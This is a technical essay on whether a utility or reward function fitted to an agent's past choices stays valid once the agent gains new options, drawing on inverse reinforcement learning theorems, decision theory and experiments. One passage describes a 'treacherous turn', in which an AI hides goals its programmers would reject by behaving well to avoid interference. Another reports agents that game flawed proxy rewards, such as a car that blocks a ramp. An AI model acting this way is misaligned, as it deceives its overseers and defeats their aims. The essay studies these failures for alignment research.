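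$$\sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s, a)\, R_2(s, a, s') = \sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s, a)\, R_1(s, a, s'),$$

$$\sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s, a)\, R_2(s, a, s') = L(s, a).$$

Two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other, since each adds up to 1. So the equations are independent and always have a solution.

For a numerical example with two states, suppose the collector's basket is either empty or full. When it is empty, the collector can dig or rest. Resting changes nothing and has no reward. When it is full, the collector carries the stone home, which empties the basket and also has no reward. Digging used to fill the basket half the time, but after the collector learns some geology, it fills the basket 60% of the time. The true reward for digging is 2 if the basket fills and 0 if it stays empty.

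Let $a$ be the fitted reward for digging when the basket fills, and $b$ the fitted reward when it stays empty. The old data require an average of 1, and we want an average of $L$ under the new law:

$$0.5a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = L.$$

The solution is $a = 5L - 4$ and $b = 6 - 5L$. The true function has $L = 1.2$, and the table compares it with the fits for $L = 100$ and $L = -100$.

| Fitted reward | Basket fills ($a$) | Basket stays empty ($b$) | Average before | Average now | Choice before | Choice now |
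|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true function | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | dig | dig |
| $L = 100$ | 496 | −494 | 1 | 100 | dig | dig |
| $L = -100$ | −504 | 506 | 1 | −100 | dig | rest |

All three functions fit the agent's past behaviour perfectly, including the rate of any mistakes. With the third function, the agent stops digging as soon as it gets better at it.

The theorem needs absurd-looking rewards, such as 500 for a failed dig, only because it allows any $L$. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, the new average must lie between −0.8 and 2.8, so the agent might still stop digging. If the geology had raised the success rate only to 51%, the average would lie between 0.82 and 1.18 with the same cap, and the agent would go on digging under every fit. A cap on rewards therefore makes small changes in the transition law safe, and guarantees for nearby environments rely on limits of this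 kind.

Skalse and Abate give an example with much smaller numbers. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so when the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the same holds for the other directions. One reward function assigns 1 to any move that goes right and −1 to any move that goes left. Another assigns −1 to a step straight right and 2 to each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor dries and the agent always moves straight, it will go right under the first function and left under the second.

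They also prove that this holds in general. For the three standard behaviour models, if the old and new transition laws differ even slightly in a single state, the reward functions that fit the past behaviour include two that rank all policies in opposite orders in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where the agent's actions make a difference. Here the observer fits the reward with the correct transition law and goes wrong only by using it under another, whereas their warning about a wrong transition law concerned an observer who is mistaken about the earlier agent's environment.

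### What simpler reward functions rule out

Theorem 4.2 depends on rewards that vary with where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, as many researchers assume, digging has the same reward whatever it uncovers, so there is no reward to redistribute among the outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note this in an appendix and add that shaping is then usually limited too, though rarely ruled out.

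Skalse and Abate later found that more ambiguity survives. Shaping followed by redistribution can give a function that depends only on the state and the action, even when the shaped function in between does not:

$$R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_1(s,a)}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s).$$

This contains the average potential under the old transition law. As in ordinary shaping, the terms cancel under that law, so old behaviour doesn't change. When the law changes, they no longer cancel, so the agent may act differently.

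In the basket example, suppose digging has a fixed reward of 1 and everything else has 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 1,000 for the full basket and 0 for the empty one changes the reward for digging to 451 and the reward for carrying a stone home to −1,000. When digging succeeded half the time, the expected later loss, discounted to the time of digging, was 450, so digging had a net value of 1 and the collector dug. At a success rate of 60%, the discounted loss is 540, so digging has a net value of −89 and the collector rests.

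In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) had already counted how much freedom remains in this setting for agents with a bonus for randomness. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k - 1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state, and Cao et al. prove that any choice of these numbers gives exactly one reward function that fits. The observer can no longer pick a separate arbitrary value for each action, as in Theorem 4.2, but a bad choice of the one number for the full basket was enough to stop the digging.

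They also prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines a reward function of this kind up to an added constant. The basket example meets their condition, so a record that included digging at both success rates would leave only the constant undetermined. An earlier agent that had worked in both summer and winter, or with both good and bad tools, may therefore have left a much more useful record than one that always faced the same conditions.

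With only one environment, researchers often pick one of the fits by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy before defining the reward to carry over to a new environment. A convention that resting and carrying have zero reward would recover the right function for the basket, but only because those rewards really are zero, which can't be confirmed from any record of the old environment. Skalse and Abate make the same point about all such restrictions, which help only if the true reward function satisfies them.

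Limiting the collector's utility to weighted sums of lattice and sparkle is also a restriction, and a severe one. It excludes redistribution, shaping and the habit-keeping utility, and leaves one free number, $w$. Varying the seasons and tools can't determine $w$, because they change how easily the collector finds stones but not what the stones are like. Villin and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums in this way, and describe what the data leave open as directions in which the weights can change without affecting the observed policy. For the collector, that direction moves weight from sparkle to lattice. Demonstrations with natural stones, however many there are, give no information about how the weight is divided between the two.

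The restriction also assumes that lattice and sparkle are the only properties that matter, but a new ontology usually adds others. Suppose the changed agent can also tell how a stone formed, and adds a bonus $u$ to the utility of every stone that formed underground. The bonus raises the utilities of A, B and C equally, so any $u$ fits the old choices. If $u$ is greater than 9, the collector keeps taking A from among the five options, whatever the value of $w$. Past choices also leave open the weight of any other property that all the old options shared.

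## Working out what the new options do to the choice

The changed agent may act differently even if it recovers the earlier agent's utility function exactly, because its options may now include something better. For a collector that always wanted lattice, the better option would be the pressed lattice.

A fixed utility function does limit how behaviour can change. Let $c(S)$ be the agent's choice from its old option set $S$, and let $T$ be a larger set that contains $S$. The economist Amartya Sen gave the name property alpha to the condition

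$$x \in S \subseteq T \ \text{ and } \ x = c(T) \;\Rightarrow\; x = c(S).$$

An option that beats everything in $T$ also beats everything in $S$, so every agent that maximises a fixed utility satisfies alpha. If no options tie, such an agent either repeats its old choice or takes a new option. The collector may stay with A or move to D or E, but it can't move to B, because A was worth more than B before the discovery and still is.

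If the collector switches to B, something else must have changed. For example, it may have learned that A is radioactive, which changes what it expects from an old option. Or the observer may have compared single actions while the agent compared whole plans. Suppose the press grows lattice around a seed, and B makes the best seed. The collector now picks up B on the hillside where it used to pick up A. Alpha still holds, because taking B home and putting it in the press is a new plan, even though it starts with an old action.

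An agent that makes random mistakes may not follow the rule every time. The Boltzmann-rational collector with $\beta = 1$ used to take A 67% of the time and B 24%. If its weights are equal and all five options are available, it takes A only 3.5% of the time and B 1.3%. It may take A one day and B the next, but A remains about 2.7 times as likely as B.

People don't always obey alpha, even on average. *Avoiding Risk in the Lab* (Lim and Ravaioli, 2021) found that adding safer options to a choice made participants more averse to risk, even when they didn't choose the added options. Adding riskier options made no detectable difference. A person who chooses this way may switch from a risky old option to a safer old one because an even safer third option has been added. If the agent chose this way before it gained the new options, a fit that values each option independently of the others would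 rest on the wrong model of its behaviour.

### How often a new option wins

How often an agent repeats its old choice depends on how many options it gains and how good they are. Suppose it used to know $n$ options and now knows $N$, and that old and new options are alike in how good they tend to be. More precisely, every ordering of the $N$ options from best to worst is equally likely. Each option then has the same chance, $1/N$, of being the best, so the chance that the best is an old one is

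$$\frac{n}{N}.$$

If the best option is an old one, it is also the one the agent used to choose. An agent with 20 old options and 1,980 new ones therefore repeats its old choice 1% of the time, even though its utility function is correct and hasn't changed. Even if learning only doubles the options in each of ten unrelated decisions, the chance that all ten choices stay the same is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

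The old options may be better or worse on average than the new ones, rather than alike as assumed. The earlier agent may have known mostly good options because it had spent years looking for them. If values follow a normal distribution and the 20 old options are on average one standard deviation better than the 1,980 new ones, the chance of repeating the old choice rises from 1% to roughly one in six. If the new options are better on average because the agent used a better understanding of physics to find them, the chance falls below 1%.

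For the stone collector, the ratio $n/N$ is $3/5$, but the actual values leave no room for chance. D is worth $10w$ and E is worth $12(1 - w)$. The first rises with $w$ and the second falls, and they are equal when

$$10w = 12(1 - w) \;\Rightarrow\; w = \tfrac{6}{11}, \qquad \text{where both are worth } \tfrac{60}{11} \approx 5.45.$$

The better of the two is therefore always worth at least 5.45, while A is worth 3, so the collector abandons A under every linear fit. The fits differ only in what replaces A, which is the pressed lattice if $w$ is above $6/11$ and the cut glass if it is below.

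So the agent can be sure that it should change its behaviour without knowing how to change it. If the true $w$ is 1 but the agent settles on $w = 0.5$, it takes the glass, which has no lattice, and does worse than if it had known no chemistry and kept taking A.

### What old preferences settle after different discoveries

An agent can gain an option in several ways, and its old preferences are a better guide in some cases than in others. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) separates the discovery of new acts, new consequences, and new links between acts and consequences. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new act. People already knew about electricity and explosions, but now they had another way to produce them. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to the New World. Yellow fever in Panama is an example of a new link. French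 doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried the fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but not that the bowls contributed to the fever.

An agent's preferences before and after a discovery cover different sets of acts, so a theory needs some assumption to connect them. Karni and Vierø use an axiom they call invariant risk preferences. It concerns lotteries, which give each consequence a stated probability. If $C$ is the set of consequences the agent knew before and $C'$ the set it knows afterwards, then

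$$p \succsim q \;\iff\; p \succsim' q \qquad \text{for all } p, q \in \Delta(C \cap C').$$

Here $\succsim$ is the old preference, $\succsim'$ is the new one, and $\Delta(C \cap C')$ is the set of lotteries over consequences known at both times. Suppose the collector would once have given up a guaranteed B for a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The axiom implies that it would still do so after hearing about the press. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, the axiom also implies that the new utility function gives every old lottery its old value, up to a choice of scale.

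When an agent discovers a new act, such a utility determines how the act ranks once the agent knows its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose the collector invents a sieve that yields A 60% of the time and C otherwise. With A, B and C worth 3, 2 and 1, the sieve is worth 2.2, so it beats a guaranteed B under every linear fit. But the agent needs to know how far apart the old values are. If B were worth 2.9, which a record of perfect choices allows, the sieve would lose to it. A record of past gambles could rule out that value.

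A new link changes only beliefs. Suppose the collector learns that the clay it always ignored sometimes holds a stone like A. It already knows what the stone is worth, so it only has to work out how likely it is to find one. Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, under which old events keep their relative likelihoods, but the rule does not determine how probable the new events are. They compare this with ordinary Bayesian theory, which doesn't specify an agent's starting probabilities either.

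Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill in the remaining probabilities by assuming that the results of different acts are independent. Suppose the collector expects a stone from the hill with probability 0.6, and learns that the clay holds one with probability 0.1. The chance of a stone from the hill and none from the clay is now 0.54, and the chance of none from either is 0.36, which keeps the old ratio of 3 to 2. The chance of a stone from both is 0.06, and from the clay alone 0.04. If the same process formed the stones in both places, the assumption fails and the collector also needs to know the correlation.

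New consequences are harder, because the axioms leave their value open. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that after such a discovery the theory doesn't make unique predictions about choices among the acts a person can actually carry out. The discovery may also undermine old beliefs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to cases where a new consequence rules out states the agent used to think possible. The collector may then lose an option they relied on and have to act differently, even if nothing new is worth taking.

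A new ontology can also divide an old outcome into several. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows for this and points out that Karni and Vierø don't. In his theory, outcomes that survive the change keep their relative values, because their utilities may change only from $u$ to $au + b$, with the same $a > 0$ and $b$ for all of them. If no outcome survives, this rule doesn't constrain the new utilities.

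The collector is almost in this position, because "shiny stone" used to be one kind of thing and now covers a range of combinations of lattice and sparkle. Armstrong's diamond-maker may face this with every outcome it cared about. Karni and Vierø's theory therefore helps most with new ways to get familiar things, but the difficulty with Armstrong's proposal comes mostly from unfamiliar things and finer distinctions.

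### Experiments on how people react to discoveries

People may violate the axiom of invariant risk preferences, though economists often treat it as harmless. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the literature on games with unawareness implicitly assumes it. If a discovery made an agent more cautious about familiar gambles, the agent might switch from one old option to another, and then no fixed utility would explain its choices both before and after the discovery.

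Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested the axiom on 437 participants. In the first 16 rounds, each participant chose between a lottery with five prizes from \$0 to \$21 and a sure payment that varied from \$9 to \$16.50. The next 16 rounds used another lottery, and one group saw only its three highest prizes, with no warning that others existed. Participants who drew one of the hidden prizes, \$0 or \$8, saw a red notice about the surprise. The last 16 rounds repeated the first 16. Ma and Schipper found no significant difference between the groups in how much they valued the original lottery. They call the result preliminary because they measured attitudes to only one lottery.

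*Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2015) reports an earlier experiment with 508 participants that suggested the opposite effect. It used a lottery whose prizes included a Twix bar and a €20 loss. One group saw every prize and probability, a second saw only the prizes, and a third began with four of the seven prizes and no probabilities. All three groups then made 16 choices involving other lotteries, which were fully described. The third group chose the high-variance lotteries least often, and the first group chose them most often. Replacing the €20 loss with a €20 gain produced the same effect, so the surprise seems to have mattered more than whether it was pleasant. Unlike the surprised group in the later experiment, the third group knew from the start that there were prizes they hadn't seen.

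Context may matter too. Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, exposed people to unawareness with a puzzle whose solutions were hard to find but easy to check. The exposure alone didn't change how much risk they took. But after greater exposure, people were more averse to risk in a later gamble framed in terms of the puzzle than in one framed neutrally.

Karni and Vierø's rule for beliefs has done better. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, showed 344 participants 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190, without telling them how many balls of each kind it held. They then added 15 balls with a new prize, either 15 or 375. This lowered the true chances of the old prizes from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, leaving their ratio unchanged. Participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes, and the ratio of those estimates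 did not change significantly in three of the four versions of the experiment. In the fourth, the change was statistically significant but very small.

With extra balls in an urn, the old world was obviously still part of the new one. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, adds a case where the whole regime might have changed. In that case, people eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. A change from Greek physics to quantum physics seems closer to this case than to the urn.

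These experiments also used prizes whose worth the participants already knew. They measured attitudes to risk and estimates of probability, but not how people rank a new kind of good against familiar ones, as the collector must do with dull lattice.

### How a wider search selects errors

A fitted utility may also be wrong. Write it as

$$U(x) = V(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $V$ is the earlier agent's true utility and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error for option $x$. An agent that picks the highest $U$ tends to pick an option whose error is positive. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse: even if the errors average zero over all options, the chosen option is usually worth less than its score.

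Suppose all the options are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The agent picks the option with the largest error, and that error grows on average with the number of options. Now suppose the agent also has an old option worth 2, which it knows well enough to value without error, and the new options are all worth 0. The agent leaves the old option if at least one new option's error exceeds 2. Each error stays below 2 with probability 0.977, so with $N$ new options the agent leaves with probability $1 - 0.977^N$.

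| New options | Average largest error | Chance of leaving the better old option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% |

Every row uses the same utility function, which gives the old option exactly the right value. The agent usually chooses well with ten new options but almost always chooses wrongly with a thousand.

A wider search can still help the agent, because options also differ in true value and the search favors those with higher true value. If true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, true value makes up half of the winning score on average. The average true value of the chosen option then rises from 1.09 with 10 options to 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. The agent overestimates its choice by more as options are added, but it still gains from the search. A wider search makes the choice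 worse only if the errors are larger among the new options, take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, or are highest where the true value is low.

A wrong weight in the collector's utility produces errors of this harmful sort. If the true weight on lattice is $w$ and the fitted one is $w'$, the error is

$$U(x, y) - V(x, y) = (w' - w)(x - y).$$

The error is zero for every natural stone and grows as a stone becomes more lopsided. With $w = 1$ and $w' = 0.5$, it is $-5$ for the pressed lattice and $+6$ for the glass.

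Maximising a linear utility also pushes the collector towards lopsided stones. Suppose it could make any mixture with $x/10 + y/12 \le 1$, so that D and E are the two extremes. It would choose D or E for every $w$ except $6/11$, where all the mixtures that use the full allowance tie. D and E each have none of one property, although every stone in the record had equal amounts of both.

### More possibilities, more problems

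Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called the general version of this danger "more possibilities, more problems". Arbital's *Context disaster*, from a reference site where he published, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Later it learns that it can tickle them, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Other ways of producing smiles still satisfy the changed goal, so the problem returns when the AI discovers heroin, and again when it becomes able to fill space with microscopic smiley faces.

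The article expresses this as a set of inequalities. Let $V$ stand for what the programmers value, on a scale where 0 is the value of never running the AI, and let $U$ be the AI's own utility function. At time $t$ the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies $\Pi_1$, and at a later time $u$ from a wider set $\Pi_2$. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policies with the highest expected $U$ that it can find in each set. The problem arises when

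$$\mathbb{E}_{Q,t}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P,t}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P,u}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0.$$

$Q$ stands for the programmers' beliefs and $P$ for the AI's. At first, the programmers and the AI both expect good results, and both may be right. The last expectation turns negative although $U$ stays the same, because the best policy in the wider set has a high $U$ and a low $V$.

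If the middle expectation is negative as well, Arbital calls the case a treacherous turn. The AI already expects a result the programmers wouldn't want, and it behaves well to keep them from interfering. This limits what tests of a weak system can show about a strong one. The case of more possibilities doesn't require deception, since the AI in the smile example may never have thought about heroin while it was weak.

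Armstrong's agent can have the same problem without any programmers, if $V$ is the earlier agent's goal. When only lattice matters and the collector takes the glass, it gets 0. If it has to give up anything to get the glass, it would have done better to stay at home.

The inequalities define the failure but don't show how often it happens. Its frequency depends on how the errors in $U$ are distributed over the new options, which is partly an experimental question.

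### Experiments with imperfect rewards

In 2022, two groups measured what happens when an agent becomes better at maximising a flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and kept each one fixed while they varied the agent's abilities by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the noise in its observations and how finely it could choose its actions. Giving the agent finer control over its actions is the closest of these changes to giving it new options, because it can then carry out plans that coarser control wouldn't allow.

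More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway. Above a certain size, the network instead stopped its car on the ramp, which blocked the cars behind it and kept traffic already on the highway moving fast. The switch was abrupt, and the researchers found similar jumps in other tasks. The stone collector also changes abruptly. As it gradually learns to make larger pieces of lattice, it keeps making its old choice until the new one is worth slightly more.

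Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the number of options directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a procedure called best-of-$n$, in which a language model wrote $n$ answers to a question and a learned reward model picked the one it scored highest. A larger reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges as the gold standard for true quality. It also supplied the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues could therefore compare the fitted reward with a known true reward, which is rarely possible outside experiments.

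They measured how far best-of-$n$ moves the answers away from the model's usual ones by

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

and found that the gold score, counted from its starting level, closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls, and would return to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. It peaked higher with larger reward models. The distance $d$ grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.2 for 10 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, about the largest number tested.

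The $\beta$ term also suggests that the errors in the learned rewards were more harmful than independent normal errors would be, especially for the answers they scored highest. If the true scores and the errors were independent and normal, the gold score would follow the $\alpha d$ part alone and never fall, because the average of the largest of $n$ normal draws grows almost in proportion to $d$. For 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, that average is between 1.30 and 1.33 times $d$.

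Both experiments used small models by present standards, and neither changed the agent's ontology. In best-of-$n$, the extra answers come from the same source as the first ones, so old and new options are alike, and the best-scoring of 60,000 answers has a 1 in 600 chance of being among the first 100. The pressed lattice and the cut glass are much less like the stones in the collector's record. The learned rewards went wrong even though the new options resembled the old ones, which makes the results more worrying for Armstrong's proposal.

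More recent theory supports the pattern. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$n$ can do as well as any method if $n$ is well chosen and the original model produces good answers often enough, but that its results can get worse when $n$ is large. The paper also presents a more cautious way of selecting answers that avoids this decline. A changed agent could try to stop at the right $n$ by considering only some of its new options. But to find that $n$, it would need to compare its fitted utility with the true one on options like these, and its record contains no such comparison.

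## Measuring how similar two situations must be for a guarantee

Turning Armstrong's "similar behaviour in similar circumstances" into a theorem requires defining both kinds of similarity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) does this for sequential decision problems.

Their definition doesn't require the agent to repeat its old actions. Let $r$ be the true reward function and $\hat r$ the fitted one. In an environment with transition law $P$, the agent follows $\hat\pi_P$, the best policy according to $\hat r$. The fitted reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition laws if

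$$\max_{\pi} J_P(r, \pi) - J_P(r, \hat\pi_P) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

Here $J_P(r, \pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, plus a bonus, weighted by $\tau$, for keeping actions random. The changed agent can therefore behave in a completely new way and still satisfy the definition, as long as the value measured by the earlier agent's goal falls by no more than $\varepsilon$. The rewards depend only on the state and the action, which rules out the construction in Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues.

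### An agent with little power reveals little

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions, which we can think of as rooms and buttons. The good room gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad room gives none, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$. When the buttons are dead, the agent spends its next step in the bad room with probability 75%, whichever button it presses. When they are weak, that probability is 25%, except that pressing the left button in the bad room raises it slightly, say to 26%.

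An expert who wants the good room and one who wants the bad room both press at random when the buttons are dead. When the buttons are weak, the first expert presses the right button in the bad room about 50.2% of the time, and the second about 49.8%. An observer would need more than 100,000 choices in that room to tell them apart with 95% confidence, so a reward function with the opposite sign fits both records almost perfectly.

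Now suppose the buttons work. In the bad room, the left button keeps the agent there and the right button takes it to the good room for ever. An agent with the true reward presses the right button 79% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward only 4%. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, following the opposite reward costs it about 4.81 in discounted value, out of a possible 16.2. (The formula in the paper puts the working button in the good room, but the figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

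An agent with little power reveals little about what it wants, so a utility fitted to its choices can contain errors that become serious when the agent gains power. Armstrong's changed agent is in this position because its recorded choices date from when it knew few ways to affect the world. The stone collector is an extreme case, since natural stones gave it no way to trade lattice for sparkle.

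The two-room data would have passed an older test. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check the condition of Cao and colleagues on two environments. The test combines the two transition laws in one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. With $n$ states, the exact policies of two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n - 1$. The dead and weak buttons pass, however weak the weak ones are, because the rank does not depend on the size of the difference. Rolland and colleagues warned that small errors in the transition laws can change the rank and gave a stricter test for estimated laws, but it still requires the observer to know the policies exactly.

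### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this yes-or-no test with angles. In the earlier basket example, a reward function consists of three numbers, for digging, resting and carrying, so it is a point in three-dimensional space. Potential shaping moves the point without changing what the agent does, and all the possible moves form a plane. The plane's tilt depends on the transition law, but the planes for different laws all contain the same line, because adding the same constant to every reward never affects behaviour. The angle between two of these planes measures how much the undetectable changes differ between the two environments.

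With more states and actions, the "planes" have more dimensions, and one angle can't describe how they lie relative to each other. We instead use a set of principal angles. To find the first, we pick the closest pair of directions, one from each plane, and measure the angle between them. We then repeat this among the directions at right angles to those already picked, until none are left. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because both planes contain the constant changes to the reward. If the second smallest is also zero, some non-constant change is undetectable in both environments. If the largest angle is small, any change that is undetectable in one environment is almost undetectable in the other.

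When the chance of a successful dig rises from 50% to 60%, the plane in the basket example turns by 2.6 degrees. The planes for dead and weak buttons are only 0.36 degrees apart, so the second record added little to the first. The planes for dead and working buttons are 49 degrees apart.

### Guarantees from one environment and from two

Suppose the record comes from one environment, with transition law $P^0$, and the recorded behaviour falls short of the best under the fitted reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$. Theorem 3.11 says that the fitted reward transfers to another law $P$ with a loss of at most

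$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0, P)\right\}.$$

$\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two reward functions the observer considers possible. The constant $\eta$ is larger when the bonus for randomness is stronger, and $\sigma$ reflects how clearly a difference in reward shows up in behaviour. More data can reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but doesn't affect the term with the angle.

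A small angle helps only if $D$ is small too. The shaping that made the collector stop digging added 450 to the reward for digging and subtracted 1,000 from the reward for carrying. Apart from its constant part, this change has a length of about 1,050, so turning the plane by 2.6 degrees exposes a part of length 47, which was enough to outweigh a true reward of 1. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the exposed part could be no longer than 1.6.

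Theorem 3.10 covers a record from two environments, $P^0$ and $P^1$. If the behaviour in each is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best under the fitted reward, that reward transfers to every possible transition law with a loss of at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2\!\left(\theta_2(P^0, P^1)/2\right)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second smallest principal angle. Dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by 2 if $\theta_2$ is 90 degrees, but by about 100,000 for the dead and weak buttons. The ideal record therefore comes from old environments that differ a lot from each other. With only one old environment, the new one has to be close to it.

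The other constants are so large that the bounds are hard to use. Consider an example with two states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 1$, rewards no larger than 1 and an even chance of starting in either state. Even with $\theta_2$ at 90 degrees, the published constants for the usual entropy bonus multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{18}$. Halving $\tau$, which makes the agent's choices less random, multiplies that factor by about a billion. For one environment, $2/\eta$ is 4,000 in the same setting. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step when $D = 2$, the angle must be less than 0.15 degrees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and they leave open how far the constants can be reduced.

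An agent concerned with only one new environment needs less than Theorem 3.10 provides. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward fitted to two environments gives the best policy in a third if and only if watching the expert there as well would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. The agent can't influence the wind, so no number of experts can reveal whether it likes a north wind. But four experts, each under a different mix of winds, were enough to find the best policy under any other mix.

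Similarly, if the earlier collector enjoyed rain but couldn't make it, its choices wouldn't show this, and a utility fitted to them would leave out rain. This omission causes no errors until the collector learns how to make rain.

### How large a change a new option is

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also relate the angles to the size of the change in the transition law. We can write a law as a table with one row for each pair of state and action, listing the probabilities of the next states. The size of the change, $\lVert P - P' \rVert$, is the spectral norm of the difference between two such tables, meaning the most by which it can stretch a vector of length 1. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, Proposition 3.9 says

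$$\sin\theta_{\max}(P, P') \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}}\;\lVert P - P' \rVert.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and as many states as actions, the right-hand side is $9\,\lVert P - P' \rVert$. A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once $\lVert P - P' \rVert$ is larger than $1/9$.

The theorems keep the states and actions fixed, so a new option must be represented as an existing action with a new effect. Suppose the collector could always pull a lever but believed it did nothing, and then learns that it starts the press. In one row of the table, probability 1 moves from one state to another. The change in that row has one entry of −1, one of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{2}$ and the bound is 12.7. The bound is informative only if the discovery shifts less than 8 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. On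 a grid with 36 squares and four moves, the limit is 2.6 points.

The norm can also exaggerate a change. If the chance of landing in the bad room drops from 75% to 25% whatever the agent does, the norm is again $\sqrt{2}$, but all the principal angles are zero because the agent's influence hasn't changed. If the agent instead used to stay in whichever room it was in, and one button in the bad room now takes it to the good room, the norm is still $\sqrt{2}$ but the largest angle is 49 degrees. An agent that has stored its old transition law can calculate the angles directly instead of using the bound.

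A more basic problem is that a new option may lead to a state the agent has never visited. Both theorems assume that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, whatever policy it follows, and their constants grow without limit as this frequency approaches zero. The earlier collector never stood beside a working press, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Villin and colleagues don't make this assumption. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on how much the best behaviour in the new environment varies with parts of the reward that none of the old environments could reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments don't reduce it. For the collector, the split between lattice and sparkle is one of these unrevealed parts of the reward.

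### Why the best choice can jump

A guarantee that actions will be similar, rather than that the loss will be small, would fail even if the fitted utility were almost exactly right. The collector switches from cut glass to pressed lattice as $w$ rises past $6/11$. At $w = 0.54$, the glass scores 5.52 and the lattice 5.40. At $w = 0.55$, the glass scores 5.40 and the lattice 5.50. Changing the weight by 0.01 therefore takes the collector from no lattice to ten grams of it.

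The loss doesn't jump in this way. If the true weight is 0.55 and the collector uses 0.54, it takes the glass and loses 0.1. More generally, if each fitted value is within $\delta$ of the true one, the option with the highest fitted value is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best option. A definition based on lost reward can therefore hold for an agent whose actions change abruptly.

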